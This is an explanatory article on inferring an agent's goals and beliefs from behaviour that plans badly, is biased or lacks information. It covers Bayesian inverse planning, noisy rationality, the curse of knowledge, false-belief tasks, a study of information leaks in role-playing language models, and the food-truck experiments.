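# Inferring the goals of agents that plan badly, are biased or lack information

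## How are goals inferred from behaviour, and why do mistakes matter?

Goal inference means working out what an agent wants from what it does. The agent can be a person, an animal or an AI system, and the observer can be a person or a computer program. People solve small versions of this problem all day. *Action understanding as inverse planning* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2009) opens with a woman who is walking down the street when she stops, turns and starts running the other way. An onlooker who sees only these few seconds of movement might guess that she is just erratic, that she changed her mind about where she was going, or that she has posted a letter and is hurrying to her next errand.

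Economists, marketers and engineers also try to infer goals from data on behaviour. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL* (Kang, 2026) mentions labour economists who study how workers choose between job offers, and health researchers who want to know how doctors weigh risk against benefit. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe what they believe is the largest published application of this kind of inference. Researchers fitted a 360-million-parameter model of travellers' route preferences to 110 million Google Maps trips, and its recommendations improved route quality by 16 to 24 per cent.

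Nearly all of this work assumes that agents do roughly what is best for them, given what they want, but real agents often don't. Herbert Simon criticised economics for making this assumption in 1955, which began the study of what came to be called bounded rationality in 1957. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality*, Simon wanted to replace "economic man", who knows every option and calculates perfectly, with an agent that has the information and computing power of real organisms.

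### States, actions, policies and rewards

Suppose a woman is driving home from work. The *state* is everything about her situation that matters to her next choice, such as where the car is, how bad the traffic is and how much fuel is left. An *action* is something she can do in that state, such as turning left, and it leads, partly by chance, to the next state. Her *policy* is the rule that determines her action, or the probability of each action, in every state she might meet. A *reward function* is a numerical description of what she wants. It might subtract 1 point for each minute on the road and 5 for a toll, and add 50 for arriving.

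Rewards add up over a journey, so a sensible driver looks past the next one. The *value* of an action counts the reward it brings at once plus the rewards that can follow:

Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ × (expected value of the next state)

Here s is the state, a is the action, R is the reward function, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes distant rewards count for less. Taking the toll road loses 5 points immediately, but it may still have the highest value if it saves half an hour.

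In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) use the term *planner* for the function that turns a reward function into a policy. A perfect planner always returns the policy with the highest expected reward. A real driver's planner includes all her errors, such as her mistaken belief that a shortcut is quick. The observer sees the states and actions but not the reward function or the planner, which causes most of the difficulties in the subject.

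### Planning in reverse

*Inverse planning* means asking which goals would make a model of the agent produce the behaviour that the observer saw. The tool for it is Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence. Baker and colleagues use it in this form:

P(goal | actions, environment) ∝ P(actions | goal, environment) × P(goal | environment)

The last factor is the prior, the probability of each goal before the agent moved. The factor in front of it is the likelihood, the probability of the actions if the agent had that goal. The sign ∝ means "proportional to", so the observer multiplies the two factors for each goal and scales the results to sum to 1.

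Suppose the driver goes home and to the gym equally often, and an observer sees her turn left at a junction. If she turns left there on 9 in 10 trips home and 3 in 10 trips to the gym, multiplying each rate by the prior probability of 0.5 gives 0.45 and 0.15. The probability that she is going home therefore rises from 50 to 75 per cent. A second turn that is also three times as likely on trips home would raise it to 90 per cent.

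An observer rarely has figures like "9 in 10" to hand. They have to come from the model of the planner, by working out what someone with each goal would do, and this is where the assumption of good planning enters. People seem to make that assumption too. Baker and colleagues showed 16 participants small dots that moved through mazes towards one of three marked goals, and asked at set points how likely each goal was. In some mazes a solid wall stood in the way, and in others the wall had a gap. When a dot went around a wall that had a gap in it, participants gave one of the goals a much lower probability than when it took the same path around a solid wall. A dot that wanted to reach that goal would have cut through. (The model behind these predictions treats the agent as knowing the whole maze, which makes the inference a good deal easier than it is in the street.)

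*Inverse reinforcement learning* is the machine-learning form of this idea. It recovers a reward function from behaviour, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward function and finds a good policy by trial and error. *Rational Inverse Reasoning* (2025), a paper on robots that learn from a few demonstrations, distinguishes inverse reinforcement learning, which looks for a reward function that makes the behaviour approximately optimal, from Bayesian inverse planning, which treats the behaviour as the output of a planner that may have limits of its own. In practice the two overlap heavily. Economists separately developed a similar approach, called dynamic discrete choice models, and Kang proves that under standard assumptions their model and a leading form of inverse reinforcement learning give identical predictions.

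### Allowing for noise

If the observer's model allowed only perfect planning, one wrong turn would ruin the inference, because every goal that made the turn a mistake would drop to probability zero. The usual remedy is *noisy rationality*, also called Boltzmann rationality, which makes better actions exponentially more likely:

P(a | s) ∝ exp(β × Q(s, a))

The number β (beta) sets how reliably the agent picks the better action. At β = 0 it chooses at random, and as β grows without limit, its probability of choosing the best action approaches 1. In between, it makes small mistakes more often than large ones, which is a decent first description of many people. When two options differ in value by 1, an agent with β = 1 takes the better one 73 per cent of the time, and an agent with β = 3 does so 95 per cent of the time. When they differ by 5, even the agent with β = 1 takes the better one more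 than 99 per cent of the time.

*Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) offers a justification for the exponential. Suppose the observer knows only that the agent accepts results that fall short of the best by a certain average amount. Many choice rules fit that description, but the one with the highest entropy, meaning the most spread-out one, adds the fewest further assumptions. That rule is the formula above, with one value of β for each size of shortfall. Economists derive the same formula without assuming that the agent makes mistakes. In the models that Rawat and Rust survey, the agent chooses perfectly but has passing reasons that the observer cannot see. If those reasons follow a particular probability distribution, the choices look exactly like noisy rationality.

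### Cake and salad

Someone at a canteen takes cake over salad 8 times in 10. Dividing the formula for cake by the formula for salad, and taking logarithms, gives:

ln(P(cake) / P(salad)) = β × (value of cake − value of salad)

With β = 1, the left side is ln(0.8 / 0.2), about 1.39, so the observer infers that cake is worth 1.39 more than salad to this person. The choices determine only the difference between the two values, in units that depend on β. With β = 2, the same choices would give a difference of 0.69.

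Now suppose the person is giving in to a temptation they regret. They prefer the salad by 1 point, but at the counter temptation adds 2.39 points to the cake's appeal. This puts the cake ahead by 1.39 points, and the person takes it 8 times in 10, as before. The observer still concludes that cake is better by 1.39, so the estimate of the person's preference has the wrong sign.

Watching for longer makes this worse. After 10 lunches, the standard error of the estimate, a measure of its uncertainty, is about 0.79, and a careful observer might still accept that the person could prefer salad. If the person keeps choosing at the same rate, the standard error falls to 0.25 after 100 lunches and 0.08 after 1,000. The estimate is then more than 17 standard errors from zero, and the observer is almost certain, wrongly, that the person does not prefer salad.

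Other kinds of data, such as ratings, might help. Anwar, Dhillon and Schoenebeck (2024), in *Recommendation and Temptation*, apply much the same split to recommender systems, the software that suggests what to watch next. In their model, each film has an "enrichment", its worth to the viewer, and a "temptation", its immediate appeal. Weighted mixes of the two determine both what the viewer picks and how they rate it afterwards. Anwar and colleagues assume that ratings depend more on enrichment than choices do, since people reflect more when they rate. Comparing ratings with choices then lets them estimate worth and appeal separately. The assumption is plausible, but choice data alone could not confirm it.

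### Mistakes with a direction

Noisy rationality was designed to model random errors, such as a driver taking the third exit when she meant to take the second. Her mistakes vary from trip to trip, so they average out over many trips. *The Neuro-Symbolic Inverse Planning Engine (NIPE)* (2023), which uses the formula, credits it only with accounting for "non-systematic deviations" from the best behaviour. Agents also make systematic errors, which do not average out.

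One source of mistakes is ignorance or false belief. In an essay on mistaken models of agents, Steinhardt and Evans describe someone who travels to a café that has already closed. An observer who assumes the person knew the closing time will conclude that they wanted a walk. In fact they wanted a drink, and their plan was sensible given their false belief that the café was open.

Limited planning is a different problem, because the agent may have all the facts but be unable to work through them. A chess beginner who can see the whole board and wants to win may still take a pawn and lose the queen three moves later. Such a *bounded agent* has too little computation, memory or attention to find the best action. In *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents*, Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues (2020) modelled agents that plan a little, act, and then plan again. Their model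 inferred goals from action sequences full of failure and backtracking more accurately than the standard Bayesian methods they compared it with.

A *biased agent* departs from its best action in a consistent direction, sometimes despite having full knowledge and plenty of time to think. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, give the example of someone who smokes every day while wishing to quit. Steinhardt and Evans simulated a milder case, in which Alice has nine days to finish a tedious task, such as writing a paper, and leaves it until the last day. After six days of delay, an observer who assumes optimal choice plus noise is very confident that she does not care about the paper. An observer whose model also allows for hyperbolic discounting, an exaggerated pull towards whatever is close in time, never becomes confident of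 that. When Alice does the work, the first observer returns to roughly the starting estimate and attributes the whole episode to noise.

A single act can fit several of these explanations. Someone who takes a drug widely known not to work may believe that it does, or may have picked up the wrong pill. They may also want the side effects, in which case they have made no mistake. Each explanation implies a different preference, so the observer cannot work out what the person wants without also considering what mistakes they may have made.

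Lowering β does not account for a systematic mistake either. *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution* (2022) argues that if noisy rationality cannot explain people's behaviour when the observer knows the reward function, it cannot recover the right reward function from their behaviour. In simulations, Chan and colleagues found that treating a biased agent as merely noisy can be worse than ignoring the behaviour and keeping the prior.

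### Predicting an agent and learning what it wants

An observer who only wants to predict behaviour can largely ignore whether the agent's choices were mistakes. If a canteen manager has sold cake with 80 out of 100 lunches, she can plan to sell it with about 80% of tomorrow's, even if some customers regret buying it. Imitation learning, a type of machine learning, similarly copies a policy from examples without assuming that the actions were good.

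Goals start to matter when the observer wants to act for someone, or when circumstances change. A helper who orders lunch for the cake-eater will order the wrong thing. And if the canteen starts taking orders a week ahead, when no cake is in sight, the person may well choose salad, and the forecast that they would choose cake will be wrong too. Governments face the same difficulty when they consider changing a policy. Denmark has taxed new cars so heavily for so long that past records show little about how buyers would respond to a lower tax. Economists whose work Rawat and Rust summarise therefore estimated consumers' preferences under the high tax and used them to compute what would happen under other rates.

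A model can predict an agent's behaviour very well and still be wrong about its goals. Rawat and Rust give an extreme case, in which the reward for each action is the logarithm of the probability that the agent takes it. With β = 1, noisy rationality then reproduces any policy perfectly in every state. But this reward function only restates the agent's habits as if they were goals, and it can give wrong predictions when the environment changes.

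Steinhardt and Evans give a less artificial example, in which someone does a boring task for 99 days to reach an important goal on day 100. A model that assumes the person enjoys boring tasks is right 99 per cent of the time. A model with the correct goal, but with small errors about how the work leads to it, could easily score lower, and an observer who ranks models by accuracy would then pick the wrong one. Steinhardt and Evans find it reasonable to object that closer observation would distinguish the two models, since people who study for an exam go about it differently from people who study for fun. But they point out that simpler models have beaten more faithful ones before. For years, the best predictors of the next word in a sentence treated language as a chain of words and ignored its grammar.

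The gap between the two tasks matters most for AI systems that are meant to outperform the human experts they learn from. The AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano observes that a perfectly accurate model of a person leads to a perfect imitation of that person, mistakes included. To do better than the person, the system needs an account of which parts of the behaviour are mistakes. Christiano writes that this account "isn't an afterthought — it's the main affair". Greater predictive accuracy will not provide it, because models that predict behaviour equally well can differ in which parts they treat as mistakes, as an impossibility theorem shows formally.

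## When must an observer keep track of what the agent knows?

An observer has to separate the facts from what the customer believes to understand why the customer walks to a closed café. Usually this isn't necessary. An observer can predict which way a colleague will walk to the lift just by knowing where the lift is and that she wants to go down. Whether the observer needs to track the agent's beliefs separately depends mainly on which of the two knows more.

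### An agent who knows more than the observer

The AI alignment researcher Abram Demski describes a case in which a separate account of the agent's knowledge is useless. Alice is smarter than Bob in every way, and Bob believes that she knows everything he knows and possibly more. He cannot predict her moves, but he expects her to achieve her goals at least as well as the best plan he can think of would. Demski calls this *Vingean agency*, after the novelist Vernor Vinge, who wrote about how hard it is to predict anyone smarter than oneself.

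If Bob does not think Alice is mistaken about anything, he can use her goals and his own beliefs to forecast what she will bring about. If he knows that she wants cheese and she turns left, he can conclude that there is probably cheese on the left. He could add that Alice believes so too, but this would not change any of his forecasts.

The reason is a standard fact about probability. Suppose Alice and Bob started with the same prior, and Bob has since learned b. Alice has learned b as well, plus something else, a, which Bob has not seen. Her probability for an event E is P(E | a, b). Bob averages this over everything that a might be:

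Σₐ P(a | b) × P(E | a, b) = Σₐ P(E and a | b) = P(E | b)

If you multiply the probability of a by the probability of E given a, you get the probability that both are true. Adding these up over every possible a gives Bob's own probability of E, so that is also his best estimate of her probability.

Suppose Bob thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that the cheese is on the left and a 40 per cent chance that it is on the right. If it is on the left, Alice smells it there 90 per cent of the time. If it is on the right, she still thinks she smells it on the left 20 per cent of the time. Bob therefore expects a 62 per cent chance that Alice smells cheese on the left, which would make her 87 per cent sure it is there. In the other 38 per cent of cases she smells nothing and would be only 16 per cent sure. Weighted by these chances, her average confidence that the cheese is on the left is 60 per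 cent, the same as Bob's.

The match holds only on average, and only for beliefs. Bob himself would always go left, yet he expects Alice to go left just 62 per cent of the time. He can be more confident about the result, because he would find the cheese at the first attempt 60 per cent of the time and expects her to find it 86 per cent of the time. (He does need some idea of how much more she knows, in this case how good her nose is.)

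### When the observer has evidence that the agent lacks

Now Bob looks round the corner and sees the cheese on the right. Alice has not looked, so her probability no longer takes account of his evidence. If b stands for what only Bob has seen, his average becomes:

Σₐ P(a | b) × P(E | a)

The derivation fails here because one factor depends on b and the other does not, so their product is no longer the probability that E and a are both true. Bob knows that the cheese is on the right, so he expects Alice to imagine a whiff from the left 20 per cent of the time. On average she will give the left a probability of about 30 per cent (0.2 × 87 + 0.8 × 16), while he gives it zero. If he used his own beliefs to predict her, he would be certain that she will turn right, and he would be wrong one time in five.

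Economists have studied the reverse of Demski's case. Camerer, Loewenstein and Weber (1989), in *The Curse of Knowledge in Economic Settings*, consider a forecaster who knows everything that another person knows, and more. To predict that person's forecast, the forecaster should ignore all the extra information. In both cases, the right calculation uses the beliefs of whoever knows less. Bob already has those beliefs if he is the one who knows less, but he has to reconstruct them if Alice is.

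Demski puts these cases on a spectrum. An Alice who knows everything Bob knows is at one end, and an Alice so simple that Bob can predict her completely is at the other. Agents who know some things the observer doesn't, but lack some of his knowledge, fall in between. An agent's place on the spectrum depends on who is observing it. Demski understands how ants find the food in his house, so for him they have very little Vingean agency. He still usually just assumes they will find it, because that takes less thought.

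One of several objections readers raised to the argument was that intelligence cannot replace evidence. Even an arbitrarily intelligent AI that has received no outside information should have a hard time inferring certain facts that people know. The observer should allow that the agent may have inferred such a fact from a pattern the observer missed, but should not be confident that it has. Demski's conclusion still holds, because he assumes that Alice has all of Bob's evidence, but it may not apply to an agent that is smarter than Bob and lacks some of that evidence.

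Another reader imagined that Alice has just invented general relativity and that Bob is a mediocre physicist. Bob knows that she believes time and space are relative, but he has no idea what this means. The reader argued that Bob should keep using Newton's physics for his own predictions, even where it contradicts Alice, so he needs a list of her known beliefs for some purposes and his own beliefs for the rest. Demski replied that Bob trusts Alice and therefore also believes that time and space are relative, although he cannot use the belief. Similarly, a car owner watching a mechanic already believes that wrenches are often useful, and can expect the mechanic to use one without keeping a separate list of mechanics' beliefs.

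Demski was less sure about his own variation, in which Alice starts writing strange mathematics on a whiteboard. Bob can learn to expect this, and even to expect the letter beta to appear often. But he learns it as a fact about Alice's behaviour, and could not have worked it out by asking what he would do in her place.

### Five ways to model an agent

People often predict what an agent will do by reasoning from its goals or by watching for its habits. Audere's online post *Relative Abstracted Agency* orders five such strategies, from those that rely most on the agent's goals to those that rely most on its inner workings.

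| Strategy | What the observer uses | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Terminalizing | The agent's goals, to predict outcomes but hardly any particular moves | An amateur predicting who will win a game against the chess program Stockfish |
| Projecting | The agent's goals, plus the observer's own skill at finding ways to reach them | A competent player facing a setting of Stockfish that they have a small chance of beating |
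| Psychologizing | The agent's goals, the observer's own skill, and the agent's particular flaws, habits and strengths | Garry Kasparov giving up pieces to steer the computer Deep Blue towards positional play, where he thought it weak |
| Mechanizing | The processes that drive the target, with little thought of goals | People predicting a jellyfish |
| Simulating | A detailed copy of the target | AIXI, a theoretical ideal with unlimited computing power |

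Demski's Bob is terminalizing, which tends to work best on targets that are much better at prediction than the observer. Mechanizing and simulating suit targets that are much worse at it. Flawed agents mostly fall under psychologizing, in which the observer works out what to do given the agent's goals, then considers how the agent is likely to differ from both the observer and an ideal agent, for example by holding a false belief. Audere also classes people's attempts to model large language models as psychologizing.

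The post includes a rough measure of how far a target is worth treating as an agent. Suppose the observer can have the true answer to one yes-or-no question, either about the target's physical state or about its utility function. The measure is the value of the answer about goals divided by the value of the answer about physical state. For a rock it should be below 1, and for a superintelligent AI above 1. (The idea draws on Vanessa Kosoy's more formal measure of how strongly a system pursues a goal.)

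One commenter asked how to separate questions about goals from questions about physical state, and also described a cat that cannot work out how to walk around a glass wall to its food, so it sits meowing at the wall. Psychologizing is clearly the right way to think about this cat, but the commenter did not know how to express it mathematically. The ratio does not help, because it compares only the two extremes and does not represent flaws or false beliefs.

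### The false-belief task

Psychologists use a standard test of whether someone can distinguish another person's beliefs from the facts. Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves the room. While she is away, Anne moves the marble to a box. Sally comes back, and the tester asks where Sally will look for the marble or where she believes it is. Children under four usually choose the box.

A version with three boxes distinguishes more kinds of observer. The agent wants an item and sees it go into box 1. She leaves, and someone moves the item to box 2. An *egocentric* observer assumes she knows what it knows, so it predicts she will look in box 2. A *factive* observer tracks only whether she knows where the item is. She doesn't, so it gives each box a probability of 1/3. A *belief-tracking* observer tracks her belief that the item is in box 1, so it predicts box 1. The term "factive" reflects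 the fact that people can know only what is true, even though they can believe what is false.

The three observers agree when the agent is fully informed, and come apart in different ways when she is not:

| What happened | Egocentric | Factive | Belief-tracking |
|---|---|---|---|
| She saw the item go into box 1, where it stayed | Box 1 | Box 1 | Box 1 |
| She saw it go into box 1, and someone then moved it to box 2 unseen | Box 2 | 1/3 each | Box 1 |
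| She saw it go into box 1, and someone then took it out and put it back unseen | Box 1 | 1/3 each | Box 1 |
| She never saw where it went, and it is in box 2 | Box 2 | 1/3 each | 1/3 each |

Bolander's *Seeing is Believing* uses formal logic to explain why the egocentric observer cannot pass Sally's test. To pass, an observer must believe that the marble is not in the basket and that Sally believes it is. If the observer also attributes all its own beliefs to Sally, it must hold that she believes the marble both is and isn't in the basket. An observer that instead adopts every belief it attributes to Sally also fails, because it would have to believe the same contradiction itself. Demski's Bob does this with Alice, which works only as long as she is never wrong.

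An observer who is wrong about where the marble is could still give the right answer by luck, so testers often also ask where the marble really is.

### When tracking knowledge is enough

The factive observer gets two of the four rows wrong, but it uses fewer cognitive resources. Suppose Alice and Bob are in a room with an apple on the table. Alice needs a second description of the table, labelled as Bob's, to record what he believes about the apple. She can record what he knows by adding a tag to her own description, marking that Bob has access to this fact. Quillien and Taylor-Davies (2026), in *Factive mindreading reflects the optimal use of limited cognitive resources*, worked out when an observer with limited capacity does best to use only the tag.

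The task is a random version of the three-box problem. An item goes into a randomly chosen box, B, and the agent sees this happen with probability Pr(A). With probability Pr(D), the item then moves to a new randomly chosen box, which may be B again. The agent never sees this move. S is the item's final location. The agent's choice follows the noisy rationality formula, so it picks B about 90 per cent of the time if it saw the item go in, and picks at random if it didn't.

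The observer sees everything and has to predict the agent's choice, Y. It already knows S, because it may want the item for itself. What it records about the agent is a compressed summary, Z, of three facts: whether the agent saw the item placed (A), whether an unseen move followed (D), and which box the item went into first (B). Quillien and Taylor-Davies call these three facts together X, and look for the summary that solves:

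maximise I(Y; Z | S), subject to I(X; Z) ≤ C

I stands for mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another. The observer wants the summary to provide as much information as possible about the agent's choice, beyond what the item's location already reveals. C is the most information the summary can contain. This set-up is called the *information bottleneck*. Quillien and Taylor-Davies assume that evolution, development or learning has approximately solved the equation for animals and people, who need not solve it themselves.

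In the main example, which has three boxes, the agent sees the item placed 20 per cent of the time, and the item is moved without her seeing 5 per cent of the time. She therefore sees the item placed but misses a later move in only 1 scene in 100. Recording only whether she knows the location takes about 0.70 bits per scene on average, while recording which box she has in mind, if any, takes about 1.04 bits. The extra detail improves predictions only in that 1 scene in 100, because in all the others she either knows where the item is or has no belief about its location.

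Quillien and Taylor-Davies let the optimisation choose the summaries, without building in any notion of knowledge or belief. With a capacity of 0.5, the best summary left out B and had two states, which worked like "knows" and "does not know". With enough capacity, further states appeared, one for each box that the agent might believe in. With five boxes, for example, a small increase in capacity raised the number of states from two to seven.

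Even observers with spare capacity did not always track beliefs. When unseen moves were rare, they mostly recorded "knows" if the agent was up to date, and recorded the box she had in mind only after an unseen move. This mixture predicts as well as full belief tracking and uses about 0.80 bits in the main example. People may do something similar. Quillien and Taylor-Davies cite experiments in which people judged what someone knows at least as fast as what that person believes, which would be surprising if they had to work out the belief first.

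Purely factive tracking was the best policy mainly when capacity was low, unseen moves were rare, and agents saw the item being placed either rarely or about half the time. More boxes also favoured it, since specifying one of many boxes takes more information. It never emerged when the observer had to use capacity to learn the item's location. When agents often saw the item and others often moved it, even observers with little capacity tracked beliefs, though noisily.

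The model predicts specific mistakes. After an unseen move, the observer with a capacity of 0.5 gave all three boxes nearly equal probability, with a slight lean towards the item's real location. It did the same when someone took the item out and put it back, although the agent's belief was then true. The factive observer had recorded that the agent no longer knew where the item was, and it had no information from which to restore her knowledge when the item returned. An observer with no capacity, which leaned towards the item's real location in every scene, did better on that test.

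Chimpanzees and rhesus macaques make this mistake. They expect an informed individual to go to the right place, but they don't expect this of an individual whose belief is true only by luck. In false-belief tasks, monkeys also seem equally surprised by every outcome, including a search in a place where the item has never been. The model fits young children less well. They usually predict the item's real location with some confidence, and the model probably gives that location too small an advantage to account for this.

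The task is also simple in other ways that make the factive observer look better than it otherwise would. An ignorant agent chooses at random, so the observer only needs to record that she does not know where the item is. If she knew only that the item was not in box 3, she would look in box 1 or 2, and the factive observer would miss this. Beliefs can also be false because someone misperceived or misunderstood something, and then there is no unseen move to alert the observer. Finally, the observer knows from the start that the agent wants the item. An egocentric observer that had to infer this could get her goal wrong too, as with the closed café.

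### The curse of knowledge

People who know more than the agent often fall somewhere between the egocentric and the belief-tracking observer. Camerer and colleagues call this the *curse of knowledge*, and measure it with a weight w:

predicted forecast = w × (forecast with all the observer's information) + (1 − w) × (forecast with only the other person's information)

At w = 0 the observer correctly ignores its extra information, and at w = 1 it assumes that everyone knows what it knows.

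To estimate w, Camerer and colleagues gave 51 business students reports on eight real companies and asked them to predict each company's earnings for 1980. Other students saw the same reports plus the actual 1980 earnings, and guessed the first group's average prediction. Their guesses leaned towards the actual earnings, even though they were paid for accuracy. Telling them the right answer after each guess made no difference. Some students also traded assets that paid out the first group's average prediction, and trading cut the bias by about half.

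One of the reports suggests how this happens. According to it, an acquisition had lowered a company's 1979 earnings by about 30 cents a share, and the effect should be smaller in 1980. Earnings then rose by about 30 cents. Someone who knows about the rise will notice the remark about the acquisition, and can easily assume that every reader would have noticed it too. People also seem unaware of the problem. In three experiments in *Misperceiving the value of information in predicting the performance of others* (Loewenstein, Moore and Weber, 2006), participants who had to predict how uninformed people would perform valued extra information even when it lowered their own earnings.

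The evidence from false-belief tasks is weaker, at least for adults. Birch and Bloom (2007), in *The Curse of Knowledge in Reasoning About False Beliefs*, told participants that Vicki puts her violin in a blue container and leaves. Her sister then moves the violin to another container and rearranges the containers, so that a red one stands where the blue one was. Participants who knew that the violin was in the red container put the chance that Vicki would look there first at 34 per cent. Those who knew only that it was in another container put the chance that she would look first in the red one at 23 per cent. The difference is moderate, at about 0.47 standard deviations.

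Ryskin and Brown-Schmidt (2014), in *Do Adults Show a Curse of Knowledge in False-Belief Reasoning?*, repeated the test in seven experiments with 3,074 people and found an effect of 0.20 standard deviations. They count this as a failure to replicate, because the original study, with about 50 people in each group, had only a 17 per cent chance of detecting an effect that small. In their second experiment, people who knew that the violin was in a purple container also gave the red one a higher rating, which is hard to attribute to the curse of knowledge.

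Farrar and Ostojić (2018), in *Does social distance modulate adults' egocentric biases when reasoning about false beliefs?*, did find the effect, at about 0.31 standard deviations across three experiments with 1,308 people in total. In their largest experiment, the effect was about as strong when the searcher was a dog. But FORRT's *The Curse of Knowledge in Reasoning About False Beliefs*, an entry in an atlas of replications, lists a further attempt from 2023 that failed.

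Experiments using other methods have found no sign that people's own knowledge biases their judgments about what someone else thinks or will do. O'Connor, Lucas and Riggs (2023), in *Rethinking Egocentric Bias*, asked people where a woman thought her keys were, and recorded the path of the computer mouse as they moved it to one of two answers. If their own knowledge had influenced them, the path should have bent towards the keys' real location, but it didn't in any of the three experiments. Haskaraca, Proft and colleagues (2023), in *How robust are egocentric and altercentric interference effects in social cognition?*, had people mark the point along a sandbox where someone would look for a buried object. Across three studies, the marks did not shift towards the object's real position.

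So adults who follow a simple story seem fairly good at setting aside what they know, and any remaining bias is small. The earnings experiments may have produced a clearer effect because they did not mark which clues an uninformed reader would miss, whereas the violin story makes it obvious what Vicki did not see.

Children have more trouble. In *Children Are Cursed*, Birch and Bloom report that three- to five-year-olds misjudged what another person knew only when they knew more than that person, and that the younger children did so more often. *Are the classic false belief tasks cursed?* reports that young children pass a false-belief task as often as older ones when they do not have to overcome this bias. Part of their difficulty may therefore come from trouble ignoring the object's real location rather than trouble understanding that beliefs can be false.

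### Language models that play less-informed characters

Some language models have a much stronger curse of knowledge than adults do. *The Curse of Knowledge in Role-Playing Language Models* (Zhang, 2026) tested models that speak as characters in games, where the model's input often contains things the character cannot know. In one scene, two mechanics say in Spanish that a mirror is hidden in the warehouse. The character does not understand Spanish, but when a companion asks what the mechanics said, the character mentions the mirror and the warehouse.

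Each scene had a twin that differed only in the hidden fact. Zhang counted how often a reply used its own scene's fact and subtracted how often it used the twin's, which removes lucky guesses. Across 11 models with downloadable weights, the difference was 67 percentage points when the character did not know the language being spoken and 72 points when they could not hear the speech. The leaks also affected actions. In four of the models, moving the hidden object raised the share of characters who searched its new location by 49 to 63 points.

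Misreading the scene explains little of this leak. When asked separately, most of the models correctly said what the character could hear and understand. The leak was still 68 points in the scenes where they got the language question right. These models could work out what the character knew but did not use it when they spoke as the character.

Five of six proprietary models rarely leaked, though this partly depended on how the input was laid out. When Zhang combined several format changes, Gemini 3.1 Pro's leakage rose from 0 to 21 points. Leakage in Gemma-4-31B, a model with downloadable weights, rose from 0 to 62 points when only the layout of the scene data changed.

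Zhang stopped the leaks by giving the models only what the character had perceived. This works in a game, where the software keeps a list of who saw and heard what. Someone watching a real agent rarely has such a list, so they must infer both the agent's beliefs and her goals from the same behaviour.

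## How can an observer infer beliefs and goals together?

To infer both an agent's beliefs and its goals from its behaviour, an observer needs a model of how the two combine to produce that behaviour. Suppose a student leaves his office to buy lunch on a campus where food trucks can park in two spots. He can see a Korean truck in the near spot, but a building hides the far spot, which might hold a Mexican truck, a Lebanese truck or nothing. Where he walks depends on what he likes to eat and on what he thinks is in the far spot.

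The standard model for such cases is the *partially observable Markov decision process* (POMDP), a decision problem in which the agent cannot see the whole state of the world, so it has to plan from its beliefs about the state.

### Planning with incomplete knowledge

The agent begins with a probability for each state the world might be in. The student might give the Mexican truck 50 per cent, the Lebanese truck 30 per cent and an empty spot 20 per cent. After taking an action a and seeing something new, o, the agent updates these probabilities with Bayes' rule:

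b′(s′) ∝ P(o | s′) × Σₛ P(s′ | s, a) × b(s)

Here b is the old belief and b′ the new one. The sum accounts for how the world may have changed since the agent last looked, and P(o | s′) is the probability of seeing o if s′ is the true state. Trucks stay where they are over lunch, so only the observation changes the student's belief. If he walks around the building and sees the Lebanese truck, the probabilities of the other two possibilities drop to zero.

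The sum does matter in the animal foraging task in *Inverse Rational Control* (Wu, Schrater and Pitkow, 2018). Food appears and disappears in two boxes, and the animal has to open a box to find out whether it holds any. Suppose the animal has just emptied a box and believes that, at each time step, food appears in an empty box with probability 0.2 and vanishes from a full one with probability 0.1. It then gives the box a 20 per cent chance of holding food after one step and 34 per cent after two (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.2). The box also shows a colour that hints at its contents. If the current colour is twice as likely when the box holds food as when it is empty, the odds double and the probability rises from 34 to 51 per cent.

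The agent plans with the same formula as before, except that its belief takes the place of the state:

Q(b, a) = Σₛ b(s) × R(s, a) + γ × (expected value of the next belief)

Say the student values a Mexican lunch at 40, a Korean one at 20 and a Lebanese one at 0, and each step costs him 1. The Korean truck is 4 steps away, so going straight there is worth 16. The corner from which he can see the far spot is 8 steps away, with the far spot 4 steps further on and the Korean truck 4 steps back. Going to look is therefore worth 28 if the Mexican truck is there and 8 if it isn't. At 50 per cent this averages 18, so he should look. If he gave the Mexican truck less than a 40 per cent chance, he should settle for Korean food. (These sums ignore discounting.)

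Looking round the corner has value only because it can improve his next choice, so the model produces information-seeking without a separate reward for curiosity. To allow for random mistakes, the observer can apply noisy rationality to Q(b, a) as usual.

### Running the model in reverse

The observer now treats both the initial belief, b₀, and the reward function, R, as unknown:

P(b₀, R | actions, scene) ∝ P(actions | b₀, R, scene) × P(b₀, R)

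The observer lists many combinations of belief and reward function. For each one, it works out what the agent could see at every step, updates the agent's belief, and calculates how probable each action was. Bayes' rule then gives a *joint distribution*, which assigns a probability to each combination.

Suppose the student walks past the Korean truck, rounds the building, sees the Lebanese truck and turns back to the Korean one. He must have hoped for something better than Korean food when he passed the first truck, and it wasn't Lebanese food, because he turned back when he saw that truck. The best remaining explanation is that he wanted Mexican food most and thought the Mexican truck was probably there, although it never came to campus that day. An egocentric observer, who assumes that the student knew where the trucks were, can't find a goal that makes the detour sensible.

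### The food-truck experiments

*Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing* (Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues, 2017) tested whether people reason this way. Sixteen participants watched short animations of such walks, with different buildings, starting points, trucks and paths. They rated how much the walker liked each truck and what he had believed about the far spot before setting off. The analysis covered 73 scenarios.

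In a second experiment, 176 participants saw a walker's path but not the three food carts he was looking for. They knew which food he preferred, and that the carts selling his two favourites might be closed. They had to judge from the path where each cart stood. If the walker looked into one hall, went to look into another and then came back to the first, participants inferred that his favourite cart was in the second hall but closed.

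Baker and colleagues compared the full model with three rivals. In one, the walker already knew where everything was, and in another, walking took him no effort. The third had no model of the walker's mind and predicted people's ratings from his movements towards or away from each spot. The table shows how closely each model's predictions correlated with people's average judgements, where 1 is a perfect correlation.

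| Model | What the walker likes | What he believed | Where the carts are |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 0.91 | 0.78 | 0.91 |
| Walker knows where everything is | 0.72 | −0.02 | 0.63 |
| Walking costs nothing | 0.75 | 0.10 | 0.46 |
| Movement cues only | 0.62 | 0.77 | 0.61 |

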